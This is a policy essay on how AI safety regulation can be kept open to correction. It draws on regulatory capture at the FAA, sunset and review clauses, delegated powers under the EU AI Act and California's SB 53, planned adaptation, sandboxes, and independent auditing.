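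The House transportation committee's September 2020 report on the two MAX crashes examined MCAS, the software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in both. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they felt undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

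Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training, though a jury later acquitted the only one charged. The FAA therefore lacked information it needed, despite its close relationship with the company.

A separate committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical. In January 2020, it found that delegation was an effective part of the system and doubted that more direct FAA involvement would have produced a safer MAX. The two inquiries' findings are partly compatible, because a regulator may need the manufacturer's expertise and may for that reason be unable to tell when the manufacturer is wrong.

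Dealing with one company also let the FAA act quickly after a later failure. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and within three weeks the FAA barred Boeing from increasing production of the model. It kept the limit until October 2025, then allowed a modest increase. The agency needed no new law, and this time it was tightening control over a company that wanted it loosened. But the danger had been widely reported, which may have made it easier for the FAA to act.

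AI testers depend on developers in some of the same ways. They need the companies' cooperation to see unreleased models, and people with the right skills often come from those companies. In *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up equity in Anthropic to lead CAISI. He lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to the company. Excluding people with such ties would protect CAISI's independence but leave it with few candidates who understand frontier models.

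### Telling the two effects apart

Having few developers should make rules easier to correct when officials can check what a company tells them, and when the companies disagree enough to expose each other's weak arguments. Publishing the results also helps, because outsiders can then notice errors that officials and developers have both missed. CAISI looked better in this respect before it stopped publishing. Companies will also be more willing to help fix mistakes that hurt them, such as an unclear form or a useless test.

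The obstacles to changing a rule should matter more when a correction would cost all the leading developers money and only they have the evidence for it. They grow if officials also want something else from these companies, such as data centres or military software. If new entrants must pay the same fixed costs to comply, the leading developers may defend a wasteful rule as well as resist a stricter one.

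A responsive regulator and a captured one might both loosen a rule quickly, so a quick loosening can't show which effect is at work. A better test would be a case in which government testers find that a rule misses a danger, the leading developers all oppose a fix, and no accident has yet forced officials to act. If officials tighten the rule within a year or two anyway, having few developers has not given the industry a veto. If they act only after people are hurt, that would support Callander's theory.

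If a leading developer objected to a cheaper rule that protected the public equally well and made entry easier, that would also suggest it was using the old rule against rivals. A company that wanted only safety and low costs would welcome the change.

Neither case has clearly arisen for frontier models. Illinois added audits that California and New York lacked, but OpenAI endorsed the bill, so it does not show whether a state can tighten a rule when the leading developers all oppose the change.

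## Which legal provisions keep a rule open to revision, and do they work?

Lawmakers can include provisions in a rule for correcting their own mistakes. How well these work depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators vote to keep it, while a law with a review clause or a delegated power stays the same until somebody changes it, and the people who could change it often have more urgent work.

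### Sunset clauses

Under a sunset clause, a law lapses unless its supporters win a vote to renew it. The testing law discussed earlier is stuck with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because the House wants to raise it and the Senate wants to lower it. Suppose the House most wants a threshold of 10^27, but would rather have no law than keep the present threshold or adopt a stricter one. The Senate most wants 10^25, followed by 10^26, but would accept 10^27 rather than have no law. If the law is about to expire, the House will agree only to 10^27, and the Senate will accept that to keep the law alive. The expiry date breaks the deadlock, but it favours the chamber that minds less if the law lapses.

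American states tried sunset clauses on a large scale in the 1970s. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) traces the idea to William O. Douglas, a financial regulator who told President Franklin Roosevelt that every agency should end within ten years, before the industry it regulated could capture it. Roosevelt did not act on the proposal. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, under which agencies would close on a set date unless legislators renewed them. By 1982, 36 states had some version, and Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) reported that a third of the states that followed Colorado had already moved to expand theirs.

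By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them. Reviews took a lot of time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, few citizens took part, and legislators closed fewer agencies than they had hoped. Alabama's legislature took on too many reviews at once to do any of them properly. The states that were happiest with the process largely gave up on closing agencies and used the deadline to make time for studying the important ones. Texas, however, closed 44 agencies and merged 11 between 1978 and 2001. Its sunset commission estimated that each dollar spent on reviews brought the state $42.50, but the commission had an interest in justifying its own work, and legislators nearly abolished it in 1993.

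A recent statistical study claims much larger benefits. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, an Archbridge Institute summary by one of the researchers, reports that output per person was about 27 per cent higher within ten years in states that adopted sunset laws. It is hard to believe that reviewing agencies could raise output that much, and the estimate shrinks considerably when the researchers leave out states without a good comparison. Their finding that gains taper off after about five years is more plausible, because the first reviews clear out a backlog of useless agencies and the agencies that remain learn how to pass the next review. Only four states put expiry dates on the rules themselves, which would be the closer parallel for an AI law, and there is little evidence on how those work.

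The USA Patriot Act shows how a sunset clause can fail for lack of information. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, including section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 a secret court accepted the government's argument that section 215 allowed it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. The text had not changed, and many legislators who voted for the later renewals did not know how officials were using it.

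Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed the phone programme in June 2013, giving critics a reason to act that the expiry date alone had not provided. Their opportunity came in June 2015, when section 215 was next up for renewal and Congress ended the bulk collection. The remaining temporary powers lapsed in March 2020 after the two chambers failed to agree on another extension.

Sunset clauses have worked better for drug user fees. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, but only for five years, and it has renewed the fees every five years since. They pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's drug review programme. If they lapsed, the FDA would have to lay off reviewers and companies would wait longer for approval, so both have reason to agree on a renewal. Before each renewal the FDA negotiates review times with the industry, consults patients'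 groups and sends the result to Congress, which often attaches other changes. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks, Congress used the renewal to let the FDA order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale.

One drawback is that drug companies help set the terms on which the FDA reviews their products. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the FDA disputed their data.

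An AI testing law would not automatically produce this kind of bargain, because some developers would be glad to see it lapse. It might do so if it also gave those developers something they would miss, such as protection from conflicting state rules.

### Review clauses

American presidents have repeatedly told agencies to review their old rules. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) lists orders from Carter, Reagan, the first President Bush and Clinton. Only Bush's 1992 order left a visible record of what agencies did, and a senior adviser on that order later found it hard to identify specific changes that resulted. In 2002 the White House budget office reported that the public had nominated 71 rules for reconsideration. It put 23 in its top category, which required agencies to defend them in writing, but by 2004 it had apparently abandoned the exercise.

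McCray and colleagues also found six policy statements that promised reviews every two, three or five years, but could not confirm that any of these reviews had taken place. The highway safety agency did carry out reviews, but this was "learning without changing". It published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, and the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

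A rule can also survive when the law requires a review and the findings are unfavourable. In 1996 the EU gave companies that compile databases a right to stop others from extracting their contents, partly to encourage firms to make more databases. The law required the Commission to report on its effects every three years, but the first report came in 2005, about four years late. The Commission found no proof that the right had increased production, since European firms were producing about as many databases in 2004 as in 1998. It listed repeal among the options, but publishers defended the right and the EU kept it. A second evaluation in 2018 also found no proven benefit, and the EU again did not repeal the right.

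A similar clause in the EU AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that, and to propose amendments "where appropriate". If the Commission proposes nothing, the law stays in force.

### Delegated power

A delegated power lets a regulator change a rule without waiting for a legislature to act. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law's official text, gives the Commission this power over the EU's compute threshold. The Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary", so it has a duty to act, but only once it judges a change necessary. An amendment takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object within three months, which they can extend to six.

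The Commission seems not to have used this power by December 2026. In late November, the version of the law on its website, dated 27 July, still set the threshold at 10^25. Bertuzzi had described the question in April as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market. The delay also affects models below the threshold. LexisNexis reports that, in an internal note from February, the Commission gave lower priority to new measures on the criteria for systemic risk, which help it decide whether to designate such models.

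Political caution may explain some of this. If the Commission raises the threshold, critics can accuse it of releasing companies from safety duties, and if it lowers the threshold, companies will complain. Leaving the threshold alone also annoys people, but it gives them no new decision to attack.

According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general make rules. The final version is weaker and has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature instead. Under the statute, the department must advise every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The aim is for the definitions to keep covering models and companies at the frontier, so the threshold seems meant to move with the technology rather than mark a fixed level of danger.

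The California statute also directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. The legislature can ignore the department's recommendations, so California's provision is in effect a review clause.

New York gave a new office within its financial regulator the power to make rules. The office could use this power to settle practical questions, such as what a report must contain, without waiting for the legislature to vote. But a regulator's rules generally can't contradict the statute that authorizes them, and New York's 10^26 figure is in the statute. The law's main duties don't begin until January 2027, so there is no record yet of how the office will use its power.

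*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for delegating the definition of "frontier model" to an agency, which would update it regularly. It cites SB 1047's $100 million cost test as a warning. Five months after legislators passed the bill, DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. Changing the test would have required a new bill. But the test also served as a promise to smaller developers that the bill would not cover them, and that promise would have been much weaker if an agency could change the definition.

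### Planned adaptation

Some regulators have combined a duty to review a rule with a serious effort to find out whether it is working. McCray and colleagues call this planned adaptation and looked for examples in American regulation, mostly of health, safety and the environment. A programme counted only if it had a prior commitment to reconsider the rule from scratch and a systematic way of producing evidence for that review.

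They started with eleven candidates from a survey of Bush's 1992 review, found twelve more by asking lawyers and officials, and added nine government-wide initiatives. They discarded more than half of these 32 because they couldn't confirm that anything had happened, or because the changes were only minor paperwork. Then they removed programmes that changed rules without gathering evidence, and programmes that gathered evidence without changing rules. Five were left:

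| Programme | Who studies the evidence | Who changes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution limits | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) researchers, checked by outside scientists | The EPA's administrator |
| Aviation safety | National Transportation Safety Board | The FAA |
| Drugs after approval | FDA monitoring, which outside experts wanted to strengthen | The FDA |
| Human nutrition | Panels of the National Academies | Agencies that use the recommended amounts |
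| Animal nutrition | Panels of the National Academies | States that regulate animal feed |

Five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate, because the search was informal and the researchers expected that others might turn up. The list is also weaker than it looks, because two of the programmes set nutrition guidelines and the researchers call the drug programme a weak form of planned adaptation.

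The air pollution programme is the most impressive. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. The EPA repeatedly missed the deadline, and began some reviews only after a lawsuit and a court order. Even so, the reviews changed how it measures airborne particles. It first targeted visible smoke, but as research linked smaller particles to worse health, it moved to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. This replaced a poor proxy with a better one, which is harder than adjusting a limit. Congress also funded a decade of research to inform the coming reviews, so officials had new evidence to consider.

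In aviation, accidents rather than set dates trigger a review of the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but has no power to make rules. Congress made it independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics said that officials had resisted the board's advice. Authorities have adopted more than 80 per cent of its more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport. An investigator that did not write a rule has less reason to defend it, so a separate investigator would be useful for AI testing too.

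Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, scientists report at least every four years. A two-thirds majority of the member countries can then tighten limits on chemicals already covered, without each country ratifying the change. The original treaty would have halved the use of the main chemicals by 1999, but by 1992 the members had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996. It helped that manufacturers were developing substitutes.

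Researchers have tried to extend planned adaptation to newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a January 2016 conference that discussed self-driving cars, synthetic biology and medicine tailored to individual patients. But regulators rarely adopt planned adaptation on their own initiative. In the main cases McCray and colleagues found, the push came from outside the agency. Officials told them they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. The researchers add that an agency that keeps changing its mind can look weak or open to political pressure.

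### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product on real customers for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with a rule relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies that entered it were about 50 per cent more likely to raise money from investors than similar companies that didn't, and raised about 15 per cent more.

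These results are good for the companies, but they don't show that the regulator learned anything or that any rule improved. Utah comes closer to showing this. In 2024 it created an office that can relax rules for companies testing AI products while the office studies the policy questions those products raise. The office began with mental health chatbots, and in 2025 the state passed a law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human and limits what companies can do with users' data.

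The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox, and lists learning about regulation among the sandboxes' purposes. The original deadline was August 2026, but Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* lists the current one as August 2027. Sandboxes probably suit a small company with one product better than a frontier developer. A bank can limit a trial to a few hundred customers and refund them if it goes wrong, while one misuse of a sufficiently dangerous model could harm people who never agreed to take part.

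### Private standards and verifiers

Governments can also leave the technical details to private bodies, as the FAA did with ASTM's standards for small aircraft. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed going much further with what they call regulatory markets. The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would design their own tests and compete for customers, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

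A private regulator could replace an outdated test within weeks and could pay enough to hire good engineers, which governments find difficult. But private regulation only works if the government can tell good regulators from bad ones. It can judge a regulator that is meant to reduce fraud by counting fraudulent transactions, but when the goal is to prevent a rare catastrophe, a careless regulator and an excellent one may both go years without an incident.

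Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a developer with a certified model would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm the model caused. Critics objected to letting a private certificate protect companies in court, and the legislature did not pass the bill that year. A related bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state, let the public report misconduct, and limited auditors' ties to the companies they audit. It did not become law in 2025 either.

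An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such limits matter a great deal. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. For some of the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

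The FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers hire their own verifier from a list of licensed ones. This is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the trial, although licensing should remove the worst verifiers. AI verifiers would also have to judge much less clear evidence than a pollution reading, which would make it easier to defend a verdict that favors the developer.

Auditors may also gain a stake in keeping the rule, as any business that depends on a legal duty can, but that doesn't mean they can block changes to it. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress made listed companies pay auditors to check their internal financial controls. Small companies complained about the cost for years, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them. The requirement still applied to larger companies, which were the auditors' more lucrative clients.

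### Building knowledge before rules

Another strategy is to begin with rules that produce information and add stricter ones once officials know more. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models recommended something like this in June 2025, under the slogan "trust but verify". Companies would disclose information, and the state would have ways to check it. The group warned that early choices can shape how a technology and its rules develop for a long time, as they did with the internet. It also wanted any threshold to come with a way to change the number or replace the measure. California adopted much of the advice on transparency, but on thresholds it adopted only a duty to make recommendations.

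*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, examines how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a partial answer to the evidence dilemma, because companies' disclosures should help lawmakers write the next rule. It also says the state still needs stronger outside evaluation, sufficiently detailed reports of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility of fully automated AI research.

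Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on building the capacity to regulate well later. They assume that within ten years AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows how. They also point out that an agency can take years to recruit experts and set up secure ways of handling information. Their first steps therefore cost companies little: reports to government, published safety plans, and protection for employees who reveal dangers. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so an engineer who found a danger by chance might not qualify.

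They estimate that Biden's reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Audits, which cost more, would come next. They think a government could do all this before deciding whether AI needs strict control.

This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open, and it is sensible if there is time. But Callander's race counts against it, because officials may not learn exactly which rule they need until developers are strong enough to block it. A government that waits also has to recognize when to stop. Winter and Bullock accept that imminent danger would call for real restrictions, but an event clear enough to persuade everybody might itself be a disaster.

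Governments have not built much capacity so far. When the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small can examine a handful of developers, but it will have trouble reconsidering the rules as well.

### The costs of flexibility

The EPA's air pollution reviews show that a flexible rule can follow politics, even though Congress designed the reviews to keep science separate from politics. In October 2018 the EPA's acting head disbanded the panel of outside specialists who advised on particles, and in 2020 the agency left the limits unchanged. In 2024, under a new president, it cut the main limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. In November 2025, after another change of president, it asked a court to throw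 out the new limit. The duty to review the limits remained in force throughout, but it did not ensure that successive administrations drew the same conclusion from the evidence.

Winter and Bullock acknowledge that people may reasonably distrust unelected officials with power over such an important technology. They would narrow that power and keep it under the supervision of Congress and the White House. This makes the agency more accountable but also easier for the White House to pressure, as happened to CAISI in 2026.

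Companies have reasons to want fixed duties. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, notes that AI companies have repeatedly asked for clear and consistent definitions. McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would rather keep a poor rule than face changes that upset their business plans. They suggest that public-interest groups may also avoid reopening old rules, because companies can afford to contest the same rule more often.

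The EU chose predictability when it delayed its high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed linking their start to the completion of technical standards, but legislators set fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension. Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to either pass another amendment or enforce the rules before the standards are finished.

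Finally, the way officials first apply a flexible rule can become fixed. Ziosi and her co-authors expect California's early decisions to shape how it manages AI risks for years, including how much detail it expects in safety frameworks and how it sorts incident reports. In Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm enforcement of the AI Act, predicts that the first three to six months of enforcement in Europe will probably "set the tone for years". If the AI Office accepts a thin report from one company in that time, other companies will expect the same treatment, and amending a threshold would not change that expectation.
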